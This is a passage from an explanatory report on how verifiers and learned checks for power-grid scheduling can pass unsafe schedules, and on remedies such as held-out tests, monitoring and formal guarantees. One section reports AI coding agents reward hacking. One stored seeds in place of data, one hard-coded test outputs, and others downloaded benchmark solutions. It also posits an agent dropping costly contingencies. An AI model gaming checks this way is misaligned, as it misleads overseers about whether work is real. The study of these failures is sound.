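The target in their main experiment was a selected risk of at most 12%, or 36 failures in 300 on average. The threshold is only 19 failures because a margin with a real risk above 12% can still have few failures by luck. The chance that such a margin would have 19 or fewer is less than 1 in 800. The experiment tested 40 margins, so the chance that it certified any bad one was at most 40 in 800, or 5%. This guarantee needs no assumption about the shape of the errors.

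Thind and colleagues checked 22 certified margins on another 200 objectives each, and the highest failure rate was 5%. They checked eight rejected margins in the same way, and those failed in 13% to 20% of cases.

The method needs 1,800 simulator runs to choose and certify a margin at one level of cost. The certificate applies only to objectives drawn in the same way as the sample, and to the same solver with the same settings. For a grid, the more important limitation is that the method assumes the simulator is correct. If the simulator were an AC power-flow program, the certificate would bound how often the learned check disagreed with the AC equations in the dangerous direction. It would not cover trees, relays or anything else missing from the AC model.

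### Learned checks on a small grid

In *Neural Networks for Encoding Dynamic Security-Constrained Optimal Power Flow*, Murzakhanov, Venzke and colleagues (2020) found the same effect, later called "selected risk", on a grid. They trained a neural network to predict whether a 14-bus grid would stay within its limits after a line failure and damp its oscillations adequately. They used 45,000 operating points, half of them safe, and kept a fifth for testing. The network classified 99% of the test points correctly.

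They then gave the network to a solver as a constraint and asked for the cheapest dispatch under each of 125 random sets of prices. Only 52.8% of the dispatches were safe. The network was wrong on 1% of test points but on 47.2% of the points the solver chose.

The stability check still helped, since only 35.2% of dispatches were safe when the solver used the AC equations without it. Murzakhanov and colleagues repaired it by requiring the network to favour "safe" over "unsafe" by a wider margin, which raised the safe share to 100% and the average cost by 0.27%. However, they chose that margin using the same 125 cases, so the 100% is weaker evidence of how the check would perform at new prices than a fresh test would be.

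Parker (2026), in *Generating adversarial inputs for a graph neural network model of AC power flow*, deliberately searched for errors in CANOS-PF, a neural network that estimates the solution of the AC equations, again on a 14-bus grid. Parker used an optimiser to find the smallest change to a training example that would make the network predict a voltage of at least 0.94, the lower limit, while the true voltage was 0.90 or less.

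The search succeeded in 64 of 90 attempts. Most successful attempts changed two or fewer inputs, and in one, setting a single plant's voltage to 0.97 was enough. In a separate search for the largest possible errors, Parker found predictions wrong by 0.08 in voltage and by 3.7 in reactive power (370 MVAr on a 100 MVA base). Customers' demand stayed fixed throughout, so a search that also varied demand could probably find worse errors.

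An operator minimising cost would not look for errors like this, and might never come across one. Parker's result shows only that they exist within the normal range of inputs and that an optimiser can find them. In many of the bad cases, plants' voltages are set close to their lower limit, and Parker suggests adding more training examples near that limit. A cost-minimising solver would reach that region if low voltages reduced the cost.

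### The missing requirement that cheap gas exposed

Selected risk can also rise even if neither the check nor the solver changes. *Financial Arbitrage and Efficient Dispatch in Wholesale Electricity Markets* (Parsons, Colbert and colleagues, 2015) describes how this happened at PJM in 2012.

PJM needed some plants in the east of its territory to support voltage there, and it needed *black start* capacity, meaning plants that can restart without power from the grid. The day-ahead software required neither. For years this didn't matter, because coal plants in the east provided both and were among the cheapest, so the solver scheduled them anyway.

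Then the price of gas fell and environmental rules made coal more expensive. The solver began to schedule gas plants, which were mostly further west and did not qualify for black start. After each day-ahead run, operators noticed what was missing, cut back gas plants and ran coal plants instead. That year, gas turbines received $138 million in compensation, largely because PJM had scheduled them a day ahead and then not used them enough. PJM eventually added the missing requirements to the software.

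Prices had moved the cheapest schedule from the safe end of the permitted region to the unsafe end, as in the example with u and v. The omission was already there, and the solver was searching no harder than before. An engineer who judged the software by its record before 2012 would have found it reliable, and a selected-risk certificate based on those years' prices would have been just as misleading.

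### Traders who profit from the difference between two models

Parsons and colleagues discuss the PJM case as background to their main subject, *virtual bidding*. In US electricity markets, traders can buy power a day ahead without intending to use it, then sell it back at the real-time price, earning the real-time price minus the day-ahead price. They can also sell power a day ahead and buy it back at the real-time price, which earns them the reverse.

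The case for allowing this is that a gap between day-ahead and real-time prices suggests the day-ahead market has scheduled too much or too little power. If real-time prices are higher, traders buy a day ahead, the market schedules more power, and the prices converge. This works if both markets use the same model and differ only in their information.

California's day-ahead market scheduled power in hourly blocks, while its real-time market worked in five-minute intervals. Demand sometimes rose within an hour faster than the available plants could follow, and the real-time price spiked. The day-ahead schedule couldn't account for these rapid increases because its model had no intervals shorter than an hour.

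Suppose the day-ahead price is $40 per MWh, and the real-time price is $38 in 99 hours out of 100 and $1,000 in the other. The average real-time price is $47.62. A trader who buys 1 MW at the day-ahead price in every hour and sells it at the real-time price loses $2 in each ordinary hour, gains $960 in the spike, and makes $762 per 100 hours. More traders will join until the day-ahead price rises to about $47.62. The average difference between the two prices, which market monitors often use to judge whether a market is working well, is then zero, even though the spikes remain.

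Parsons and colleagues argue that the extra day-ahead demand is a mistake both in ordinary hours, when it raises a price that was already too high, and in the rare spikes, when it has procured the wrong sort of capacity. They call the traders' profits in such cases "a purely parasitic drain".

The market pays traders to close a price gap, and they can do so without fixing its cause, breaking a rule or even knowing why the gap exists. Manheim and Garrabrant would call this a *cobra effect*, after the story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

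There is evidence that virtual bidding did what its supporters hoped, at least for prices. Jha and Wolak (2019) found that opportunities for profitable arbitrage in California shrank significantly after the market admitted purely financial traders. Parsons and colleagues also found that average prices had converged, but they dispute whether this shows a better schedule. Their argument rests on one case study and a numerical illustration, and it concerns wasted money. They do not show that virtual bids made any schedule unsafe.

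### How many accepted proposals are unsafe

A proposer can put pressure on a check simply by trying again after each rejection. Let p be the share of its proposals that are safe, t the probability that the verifier accepts a safe proposal, and f the probability that it accepts an unsafe one. Out of all proposals, a share pt is safe and accepted, and a share (1 − p)f is unsafe and accepted. The unsafe share of accepted proposals is therefore

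(1 − p)f / ((1 − p)f + pt)

The table shows the result for 1,000 proposals when the verifier accepts every safe proposal and 5% of unsafe ones.

| Share of proposals that are safe | Accepted | Accepted but unsafe | Unsafe share of accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 905 | 5 | 0.6% |
| 50% | 525 | 25 | 4.8% |
| 10% | 145 | 45 | 31% |

The verifier is the same in each row, but a pass means much less when it comes from a poor proposer. Extra attempts don't help if the proposer draws each one independently, because the first accepted proposal is still a random member of the accepted group, however many rejections came before it.

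When problems vary in difficulty, extra attempts increase the share of accepted proposals that are unsafe. Suppose half the problems are easy, with p at 90%, and half are hard, with p at 10%. With one attempt per problem, 4.8% of accepted proposals are unsafe, because most hard problems produce no accepted proposal. With unlimited attempts, every problem eventually produces one, and the unsafe share rises to 16%.

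*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) makes this argument about language models that write code and retry until it passes a set of tests. The study used a benchmark's ordinary tests as the verifier and a much larger set of tests to check which accepted programs were correct. Weaker models produced more false acceptances, and some could not match a single attempt by a stronger model even with unlimited retries. When the study assigned a penalty to each false acceptance, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and for weak models it could be zero.

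Later work supports the argument in other settings. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, studied mathematics problems where the verifier checked only the final answer. Models often reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, and drawing more samples or using better search methods did not fix this.

The models in both studies are now old, and better ones have a higher p, which lowers the unsafe share if the tests stay the same. The formula does not depend on the model. Stroebl and colleagues point out that the formula sets no ceiling when f is zero, as with a sound proof checker. A grid solver may have an f close to zero for the limits written in its grid model, but not for everything operators care about.

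The values of p and f would be difficult to estimate for a real grid, because unit commitment studies report how many proposals satisfy the model's limits, and neither value can be worked out from that. A grid check's errors are also systematic. A solver that doesn't model voltages accepts the invented town's unsafe schedule every evening, so f is 100% for that fault, though it may be zero for a plant that exceeds its maximum output. The 5% in the table is an average over faults, so it changes if the proposer starts making different mistakes.

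### When training changes the mistakes

So far, p and f have stayed fixed while the proposer tried again. But training uses the verifier's verdicts to change the proposals.

Of every 1,000 proposals from the proposer in the first row of the table, 900 are safe, 95 have faults that the verifier detects, and 5 have faults that it misses. The proposer is then trained until every proposal passes. If training turns all 95 rejected proposals into safe ones, 0.5% of accepted proposals are unsafe, a slightly smaller share than before. If it turns them into proposals whose faults the verifier misses, 10% are unsafe. The pass rate rises from 90.5% to 100% in both cases, and so does f, so neither number shows whether training has helped.

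Optimisation favours the change that is easier to find and scores better. In the invented town, leaving the gas plant off saves $2,000 a day and breaks no limit in the solver's model, so a proposer rewarded for low cost and for passing the check would learn to leave it off.

Krentsel and colleagues define *reward hacking* as a false acceptance that optimisation selects because it benefits from a requirement gap or a model gap. The definition excludes a mistake that merely passes the check, and it doesn't require an intention to deceive. In one of their examples, an optimiser that had to balance work among the parts of an AI model improved its score by sending some parts no work.

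The clearest case is in *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026). AI agents wrote *key-value stores*, programs that save a value under a name and return it on request. The agents tried to make each store as fast as possible, and the tests checked that each request returned the value last saved under that name.

After about 12 rounds without progress, speed suddenly rose about sixfold. A human reviewer was suspicious and read the code. The agent had found that the benchmark generated each value from the name and a 16-byte seed, so it kept only the seed and recalculated the value whenever a test read it. Every answer was correct, but the store held no values and would have been useless with real customers' data.

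Nobody had written down that a store must keep the data it is given, which is a requirement gap. There was also a model gap, because the benchmark's values were predictable and real ones are not. Liu and colleagues recommend adding hidden randomness to the values and restarting the store during tests to see what data survives. They also found a subtler shortcut on another workload, where the names were consecutive whole numbers and an agent used each number directly as a position in memory. This would fail with ordinary names but would be a legitimate optimisation for a customer whose names really were consecutive numbers, so whether it counted as a hack depended on a requirement that nobody had stated.

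*SpecBench* (2026), a test of coding agents on long tasks, found that deliberate exploits of the visible tests were rare. More often, each feature worked alone but failed in combination with others. In one deliberate exploit, an agent that was supposed to write a compiler ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

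*K2-Horizon* (2026), which introduces a family of open language models, reports an audit of 500 successful runs that flagged 24, or 4.8%, as reward hacking. The flagged runs came from only 10 of the 89 tasks, and in four of those runs the agent had downloaded the benchmark's own solution. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes a task in which the expected answers were in a folder, but the agent ignored them and wrote a real program. So training against a flawed check does not always lead to exploitation, even when the opportunity exists. An overall rate can also hide a few tasks where exploitation is common.

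### How much pressure a learned proposer adds

This does not apply directly to neural networks that give a grid solver a warm start. An exact solver that runs until its optimality gap is zero reaches the same cost from any starting schedule, so it was already optimising as far as its constraints allowed before anyone added a neural network.

A warm start can influence which schedule the solver returns within its tolerance, but there is no particular reason to expect a network trained to imitate past schedules to favour unsafe ones. Speed may matter more, because some of the safety in today's schedules may come from solvers stopping early. In the invented town, a solver with a tolerance of $2,500 a day may happen to return a schedule that keeps the gas plant on, even though it costs $2,000 a day more than the cheapest one. If a faster pipeline let the operator tighten the tolerance to $100,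 the solver could no longer accept that schedule.

Learning adds optimisation pressure when it replaces or changes part of the check. Murzakhanov and colleagues' network added pressure because the solver could exploit the network's errors, which the original equations did not contain. A proposer trained on the verifier's verdicts could also add pressure if operators used its output without solving the problem again. An AI agent with permission to edit the solver's inputs could do the same. Unlike a warm start, it might be able to choose which contingencies to screen out, and if its reward were low cost, it would have a reason to drop the expensive ones.

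Murzakhanov and colleagues show that a solver can exploit a learned check, and Parker shows that an optimiser can easily find errors in a neural power-flow model when it searches for them. But no published study seems to have trained a grid proposer against a conventional solver and measured whether false acceptances became more common. Pramita and O'Sullivan did train a proposer by reinforcement learning, but their test system had no lines or voltages, so a schedule could not violate line or voltage limits.

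Optimising against a check may well widen the gap less on grids than in software. A coding agent can write almost any program and can sometimes tamper with the tests, while a unit commitment proposer only fills in a table of on/off decisions. Also, an exact solver has already found the cheapest schedule its model allows, whether or not that schedule is safe, so a proposer has little left to discover.

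Researchers could settle the question by training a proposer against a DC check for longer and longer, running every accepted schedule through an AC power flow, and counting the violations at each stage. They would also need to compare these counts with those for an exact solver's schedules on the same cases. If the solver's schedules failed just as often, the training would not have added to the existing danger.

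## Ways to narrow the gap, and their limits

An engineer who learns that a verifier has passed unsafe schedules can give it a better model, tighten its limits, add a second verifier, or look for omissions in the written requirements. The engineer can also use experience from the real grid to correct all of these. Every remedy takes time or money, and a remedy for one omission usually does little to fix the others.

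### Cheap checks first

Krentsel and colleagues recommend running faster, less realistic evaluators first, to discard bad candidates before running slower, more realistic ones. On a grid, the order would be DC power flow, AC power flow, and then a time-domain simulation, which follows voltages and rotor speeds over time. Suppose these take a second, a minute and an hour per schedule. Simulating 100 schedules would take 100 hours. If the DC check rejects 80 of them and the AC check rejects 15 of the other 20, the whole process takes less than five and a half hours.

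A later check can catch a bad schedule that the DC check passes, but no later check will test a good schedule that the DC check rejects. The DC model with loss factors, which calculated false overloads around Lyon, would therefore make a poor first filter. Krentsel and colleagues regard calibrating each stage against the next as an open research problem.

When a later check rejects a schedule, the solver needs a new constraint, or it will return the same schedule again. The crudest constraint bans the exact combination of plants. If u_g is 1 when plant g is on and 0 when it is off, the ban for a given hour is:

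Σ (1 − u_g) over plants that were on + Σ u_g over plants that were off ≥ 1

This requires at least one plant to switch on or off. In the invented town, the solver could satisfy it by switching an unrelated plant far away and leaving the gas plant off. With 50 plants on the grid, about 560 trillion combinations leave the gas plant off, which is too many to ban one at a time.

A useful constraint has to describe the cause of the problem. If the town's reactive demand stays at 30% of its active demand, the AC equations put the voltage below 95% whenever demand exceeds about 64 MW and the gas plant is off. The engineer can therefore require the plant to run whenever demand is above that level. If the next round of checks also tests the loss of one line and requires voltage to stay above 90% afterward, the threshold falls to about 53 MW. With this rule, the solver commits the plant on the evenings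 that need it, although its model still doesn't include voltages. Someone has to recalculate the threshold whenever the network changes, and the rule covers only problems that the most realistic check can detect.

### Tightened limits and the schedules they reject

The 53 MW threshold assumes a perfect forecast. Suppose forecast errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 4 MW. On an evening with a forecast of 52 MW, the solver leaves the plant off, and there is a 40% chance that demand will exceed 53 MW. If the engineer lowers the threshold to 45 MW, that chance is at most about 2% on any evening when the plant is off.

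If 60 evenings a year have forecasts spread evenly between 45 and 53 MW, running the plant on all of them costs $120,000 at $2,000 an evening. Leaving it off would have been safe on about 48 of those evenings. Whether the margin is worth the cost depends on how much damage low voltage would do on the other 12, and the solver cannot calculate that.

Engineers can choose a margin more carefully by testing the solver's own answers, as in the selected-risk calibration of Thind and colleagues, but they also have to tighten the right limit. Lowering every line limit by 10% would help in the town, where heavily loaded lines pull the voltage down. In Spain in April 2025, however, the danger was high voltage, and lightly loaded lines made it worse, so reducing flows on every line could have pushed the grid closer to the point where plants disconnected.

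### Checking the voltage at the relays

After the Iberian blackout, Albustami and Taha (2026), in *The Iberian Blackout*, developed a check aimed at the omission that had mattered most there. It calculates the voltage at each plant's own protective relay, where ordinary studies often stop at the transmission grid. The relay's margin is

h = V_trip − z

where V_trip is the voltage that trips the relay and z is the voltage there now. For each event on a list, such as the loss of a plant or a sudden fall in solar output, the method calculates how far z would rise over the next second or two and divides the rise by h. A score of 1 means the voltage reaches the relay's threshold.

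To follow a cascade, the method adds the scores. Suppose a plant has a margin of 0.02 per unit and an event raises its voltage by 0.012, which uses 60% of the margin. If the same event trips a neighbouring plant, and that loss adds another 0.010, the total is 110% and the method predicts that the first plant may trip too. It certifies a plant as safe only if the score is below 95%. If the data cannot establish that the margin is positive, it reports that they are insufficient.

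Albustami and Taha compared the method with full simulations on four standard test grids, including a model of Great Britain with 2,224 buses. They gave each grid light demand and added renewable plants with fixed power factors, most of them operating close to their trip voltage. They also adjusted a synthetic 2,000-bus grid to resemble Spain before the blackout. In the table, an event counts as dangerous if it tripped at least one other plant in the simulation within one second (two seconds on the 2,000-bus grid).

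| | Four standard grids | 2,000-bus grid |
|---|---|---|
| Events tested | 185 | 74 |
| Dangerous events | 55 | 33 |
| Dangerous events flagged | 55 | 33 |
| Safe events flagged | 5 | 11 |
| Events certified as safe | 122 | 25 |
| Certified events that tripped another plant | 0 | 0 |

The remaining few events were borderline, or their simulations stopped early. Checking all 74 events on the larger grid took 220 seconds, while simulating them took 11,148. In the simulated collapse of that grid, a fall in renewable output set off the cascade, and the method flagged it in advance.

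Missing none of the 88 dangerous events is a very good result, but even if those events were a random sample of what a real grid would face, the true miss rate could still be about 3%. False alarms were also more common on the stressed 2,000-bus grid, where the method flagged 28% of safe events, compared with 4% on the standard grids. In total, 46 of the 74 events on the stressed grid raised an alarm, so an operator would learn mainly that the grid was in a bad state.

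The certificates also cover only short periods. In one case the method certified that a grid would stay safe for two seconds after a loss of demand, and all four renewable plants on the grid tripped between 2.4 and 2.9 seconds after the loss.

The method needs data that operators often lack. With direct measurements at the plants, accurate to 0.2% of nominal voltage, it certified 110 of the 185 events. When it had to calculate the relay's voltage from the transformer's tap position and the plant's measured output, it certified 61. Without the output measurements, it certified none. The first expense would be meters, since one lesson of the Iberian blackout was how little operators knew about voltages inside plants.

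Some dangerous events happen too fast to stop, even if they have been identified. Albustami and Taha looked for fast corrections to 60 events that would each bring some relay to its threshold, and found sufficient ones for 34. In most of the others, the voltage jumped too far before any equipment could respond. The location of a correction mattered as much as its size. In one case, the renewable plants prevented every trip by absorbing an extra 73 MVAr themselves, while fast-acting devices with a combined capacity of 400 MVAr could not do so alone.

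Operators have to act before an uncorrectable event happens, for example by postponing a switching action or reconnecting a reactor. They could also have the renewable plants control voltage. When Albustami and Taha did this on the 2,000-bus grid, none of the plants tripped, and the grid stayed intact.

### Checks that don't share the same mistake

Albustami and Taha tested their method against simulations of the same models it uses, so an error in the models would not have shown up as a missed trip. They acknowledge that a comparison with field measurements is still needed.

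A similar problem arises when AC failures become constraints for the solver. Because the AC check then helps choose the schedule, passing it is weaker evidence that the schedule is safe. Krentsel and colleagues advise basing the final evaluation on inputs not used during development. A grid operator could hold back some recorded days, some contingencies, or the time-domain simulation. Developers would then have to avoid using those results to train the proposer, add constraints, or choose between versions.

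Choosing between versions is the easiest of these to overlook. Suppose developers train 20 versions of a proposer, each of which produces an unsafe schedule on 5% of days. They test all 20 on the same 100 held-back days and keep the one with the fewest failures. If the versions fail independently, the one they keep will fail on only 1.4 of those days on average, although it is no safer than the rest. The developers would need another set of unused days to estimate its true failure rate. A grid produces only 365 days of data a year, and older data becomes less useful as the network changes.

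Adding a second verifier helps if it makes different mistakes. Suppose two verifiers each miss 10% of unsafe schedules. If their misses are independent, both miss the same schedule 1% of the time. If half of each verifier's misses come from a shared omission, such as leaving out voltages, both miss the same schedule about 5.3% of the time. Adding a third verifier with the same omission lowers this only to 5.0%. Krentsel and colleagues make the same point about AI agents that review each other's code. They argue that adding reviewers who work from the same requirements and model makes the review more thorough but provides no new evidence that the requirements or model are right.

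*Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* (Dubray, 2026) describes the payment software at Dubray's restaurant, which has to keep the register, the card terminal and the payment company in agreement. AI agents audited it with a mathematical model and an emulator, a program that imitates the payment company's service, and found seven gaps in how the software handled failures. But the software misread the format of the real service's replies, and the emulator contained the same mistake, so the two agreed. As a result, a procedure for recovering lost payments could never run against the real service. A single query to the payment company's test system revealed the error.

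This is one small system, and a shared mistake is less surprising because models from the same AI family wrote the code and audited it. But grid operators also often share models and methods. Before the Iberian blackout, the regional coordination centres also checked Spain's plans. They too looked for N-1 violations, so their agreement was weak evidence about relay settings or the speed of voltage control.

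A second check is more valuable when it uses a different source of information from the first. A ground survey can contradict a line's rating, and a meter can contradict a database that lists a line as in service. In Ohio in 2003, the operator dismissed an independent check, a phone call from the neighbouring utility. Independent evidence will sometimes conflict with the main system, so someone needs the authority and time to find out which is right.

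### Breaking the system on purpose

A verifier can also pass an unsafe schedule because its written requirements are too weak. One way to detect this is to introduce a fault deliberately and see whether the check still passes. The best evidence comes from verified software, where a mathematical proof closes the evaluation gap, so any remaining fault must lie in the requirements or the model.

*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study in which Fonseca and colleagues found faults in the specifications of three formally verified distributed systems. One of the systems, IronFleet, kept copies of the same data on several computers. Messages between computers can arrive twice, so the program detected duplicates and carried out each request only once, but the specification did not require this. When Fonseca and colleagues disabled the duplicate detection with a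 small patch, the program still passed verification. If the requests had been bank transfers, the patched program could have made the same transfer twice.

Before 2012, PJM's day-ahead software had the same kind of weakness because it did not require the black start capacity that coal plants supplied. In both cases, the omission became visible only when the service disappeared.

Other verified systems have had problems like IronFleet's. According to Silva and colleagues, a later tool called IronSpec found ten specification bugs in six verified systems, and each bug let an incorrect program pass. Their own tool, DafnyCert, automates the search for specification bugs in programs written in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. It makes small changes to a program, keeps the changed versions that still pass the verifier, and compares their outputs with the original's. If the outputs differ,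 the specification allows more than one answer, and Silva and colleagues call it *weak*.

One example program calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too long. The specification required only that the answer not be negative. DafnyCert replaced the entire program with an instruction to return zero, and both versions passed verification. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original returned 462 and the replacement returned 0.

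Silva and colleagues classified the specifications of 3,910 small programs from two benchmarks and found that 3,323 (85%) were weak. The benchmarks' own labels were wrong in 16.3% of cases. In the hand-labelled benchmark, 19 of the 20 errors were weak specifications labelled as strong, so careful readers do miss weak specifications.

However, "strong" here means that a specification allows exactly one output for each input, and that output may still be wrong. For example, a specification requiring the ladder program to return zero for every input would be strong but wrong. The limits in unit commitment are meant to allow many schedules, so a grid verifier should be weak in this sense. For a grid, it is more useful to ask whether the verifier rejects schedules that engineers already know are bad.

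Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Proof*, include a test that would transfer well. They accept a specification for a software repair only if the old, faulty code fails it. A grid operator could do something similar in two ways:

1. Take past schedules that operators had to correct, remove the corrections, and check that the verifier rejects them.
2. Take a good schedule, switch off one plant or disconnect one reactor, and run the result through the most accurate simulation available. If the simulation finds a violation and the verifier passes the schedule, the verifier has a gap.

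In the town, switching off the gas plant would expose the missing voltage limit on the first attempt. A computer can try thousands of such changes overnight, but this method finds only faults that somebody thinks to introduce and that the simulation can show. Before July 2024, an engineer in Virginia would have had little reason to simulate six short circuits in 82 seconds, and even if the engineer had tried, the model of the data centres would have shown nothing unusual.

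### Who writes a good specification?

Ma and colleagues give the best recent estimate of how much a good specification helps. They wrote formal specifications for 500 real bug reports from large Python projects and asked an AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, to fix the bugs. About a quarter of the fixes that passed every hidden test still failed on some other input. Giving the model a correct formal specification raised the share of bugs it fixed from 85.0% to 95.1%.

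When it had to write the specification itself, it did no better than without one. Only 56% of the specifications it wrote passed an audit, and most of those that failed constrained only part of the required behaviour. The comparison also favours the correct specifications, because Ma and colleagues prepared them with access to the known fix and the hidden tests, neither of which an engineer has when writing limits for a new kind of grid equipment.

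Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, tested specification writing separately on 581 programming contest problems. A specification had to accept valid inputs and correct outputs, and reject invalid inputs and wrong outputs. For instance, if a problem asks for the first position of a number in a list, a specification that accepts any position of that number is too weak. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote faithful specifications for 77.8% of the problems, and other leading models did so for 51.1% to 57.8%. The models often failed on problems they could solve in code.

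Agarwal and colleagues also had a language model judge the specifications by reading them. The model missed 26% of the failures they found by running the specifications on test cases, some of which contestants had designed to break each other's programs. An AI reviewer alone would therefore be a weak safeguard for a grid's written limits.

Newer models will probably write better specifications. But a contest problem states nearly everything its answer must satisfy, while some of a grid's requirements exist only in its operators' habits.

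### Learning from the real grid

Operators can compare their models with recorded disturbances, as engineers did after the western North American outage of 1996. The two can still differ widely. In the last minute before the first large trip in the Iberian blackout, the voltage near Granada rose by 16 to 17 kV, but Albustami and Taha report that the expert panel's steady-state models reproduced only 3 to 4 kV of that rise. The panel had months to work and knew what had happened, so a day-ahead study with the same kind of model would hardly have done better.

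Such a comparison can also mislead when the model matches the event, because two errors in the model may cancel out in one event and add up in the next. Engineers can guard against this by fitting a model to some disturbances and testing it on others. Large disturbances are rare, so most of the evidence has to come from small ones, in which relays and limiters may never operate.

Between disturbances, operators can monitor the assumptions that each pass depends on. On a mild evening when the gas plant is off, the record for the town might look like this:

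| Assumption | Measurement | Response if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Both lines are in service | Breaker positions and the flow on each line | Start the gas plant |
| Demand stays below 53 MW | Meter at the town's substation | Start the gas plant |
| The wind near the lines is at least as strong as the ratings assume | Weather station | Lower the ratings and repeat the check |
| The gas plant can start within 90 minutes | Report from the plant's staff | Keep the plant running |

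The alarms must sound early enough for the response to work. If demand rises by 10 MW an hour and the plant needs an hour and a half to start, an alarm at 53 MW comes too late. It would have to sound at 38 MW or use a forecast.

Spain had no such monitor for reactive power. Red Eléctrica calculated whether conventional plants had absorbed as much as its plans assumed only afterwards, for payments and monthly reports. A live comparison would have shown the shortfall while operators could still start other plants.

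Monitoring can produce frequent false alarms. If an operator monitors 200 assumptions and each triggers a false alarm once every 1,000 hours, there will be about five a day. Monitors built from the verifier's list of assumptions will also miss any assumption that isn't on the list, so Krentsel and colleagues recommend adding measurements from independent sources.

Overrides are another source of information if operators record why they made them. An entry for the gas plant could give the condition ("one line out, demand above 45 MW"), the evidence, the person responsible, and an event that should prompt a review, such as new voltage equipment in the town. An engineer could then turn a repeated override into a constraint, and remove the constraint when the reason for it disappears. A neural network trained on the records could learn the condition as well as the decision.

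Krentsel and colleagues propose keeping lessons from software failures in much the same form, but they warn that early expert systems, which stored specialists' knowledge as written rules, became inconsistent and expensive to maintain as the rules multiplied. An operator who adds a rule after every incident and never removes one can expect the same problems.

New tools should also run in parallel with the old process before anyone relies on them. The new tool produces a schedule every day, but the operator uses the old process's schedule. This is a good way to find crashes, bad data and strange proposals without risk. But because the new schedule never takes effect, nobody learns how the real grid would have responded to it. Engineers have to simulate the outcome, which brings back the model gap.

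Rare problems may not appear during a trial. If a tool fails under conditions that occur on one day in 1,000, a 90-day trial has about a 9% chance of including such a day. For a 95% chance, the trial would have to last more than eight years. Engineers can shorten the wait by replaying difficult days from the past. They can then give the tool control of a few plants or hours before expanding its control.

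Finally, operators can keep a fallback schedule ready, usually a more expensive one that they have checked thoroughly. The grid must be able to switch to it from its present state. If the town's fallback needs the gas plant and the plant takes 90 minutes to start, the town has no fallback for those 90 minutes. Staff also need to practise switching to the fallback. Krentsel and colleagues cite research showing that automation can leave people responsible for the rarest and hardest cases while taking away the routine work that kept them skilled.

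### Can anyone guarantee the result?

Some researchers think much stronger assurance is possible. In *Towards guaranteed safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues propose that an AI system should come with a quantified guarantee, based on an explicit model of the world, a formal safety specification and a verifier that checks a proof. The AI system itself can be a neural network that nobody understands, because people need to trust only the world model, the specification and the verifier.

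The British research agency ARIA runs a £59 million programme based on this idea. Its director, Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis of May 2026, gives the example of a specification that puts an upper limit on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. The programme also aims to represent uncertainties that nobody can put a probability on. In simplified form, such a guarantee covers a whole set of models, 𝓜:

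P(harm in model m) ≤ ε for every m in 𝓜

For the town, the set might include every demand up to 53 MW, a range of reactive demands, and the loss of either line.

If Krentsel and colleagues are right that nobody can generally certify such a set as complete, the real risk has two parts:

P(harm) ≤ ε + P(the real grid is outside 𝓜)

The proof establishes only the first part. If ε is one in a million and there is a 1% chance that the models omit something important, the guarantee limits the risk to about 1%. Making ε smaller would barely lower that limit.

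Supporters of guaranteed safety reasonably reply that a model doesn't need to describe the world exactly if it is pessimistic enough to include everything that could happen. Ammann also proposes monitors that compare incoming observations with the model, and a backup controller that takes over when necessary, with a guarantee that covers the whole combination. She accepts that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will rest increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people must then examine carefully. A short list of explicit assumptions is easier to examine than a neural network. As practical evidence, she cites a US military research programme in which formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a manned helicopter.

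Pessimistic assumptions can leave nothing to certify. When Albustami and Taha assumed that each relay's trip voltage was uncertain by only 1% of nominal, they lost every certificate on two of their test grids and all but one on a third. A backup controller also needs time to act, and the Iberian cascade left very little time. Monitors, meanwhile, check only the assumptions that somebody has listed.

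Still, engineers cannot certify these gaps closed for bridges or aircraft either. Krentsel and colleagues recommend proofs, monitors and fallbacks, and they accept that people can close both gaps for a narrow property in a bounded system. The two sides mostly agree on what engineers should do but differ on how much confidence the resulting number deserves. For a whole power grid, Krentsel and colleagues have the better argument, because equipment, weather and customers' behaviour keep changing and no proof can limit the second part of the risk. For a component with few inputs, such as the logic of a single relay, engineers could trust a guarantee almost as stated.

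ARIA's programme hasn't yet tested the idea on a grid at scale. It originally aimed to show that AI could work in critical industries behind a verified "gatekeeper", and so build support for deploying powerful AI only that way. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains that AI had advanced faster than expected, so the programme no longer needed to pay for specialised machine learning. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for that work to tools for modelling and proof.

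The change also affected work on physical systems. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's web page, reports that the agency dropped a planned second round of funding for such work and made cybersecurity its main focus. Projects from the first round will run to completion. They appear to include SAGEflex, a grid project announced in April 2025 in the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). SAGEflex aims to use AI agents that learn by trial and error to coordinate large numbers of small devices at the edge of the grid. According to the University of Oxford's *SAGEflex*, the lack of safety guarantees has so far kept system operators from adopting such agents.

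Ammann still lists grid balancing among the possible uses of the tools, and the programme runs until the end of 2027. But in the 2025 interview, Dalrymple's leading candidate for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections that power grids and other critical systems now use. It would protect the messages between control rooms and plants but not check the schedules in them.
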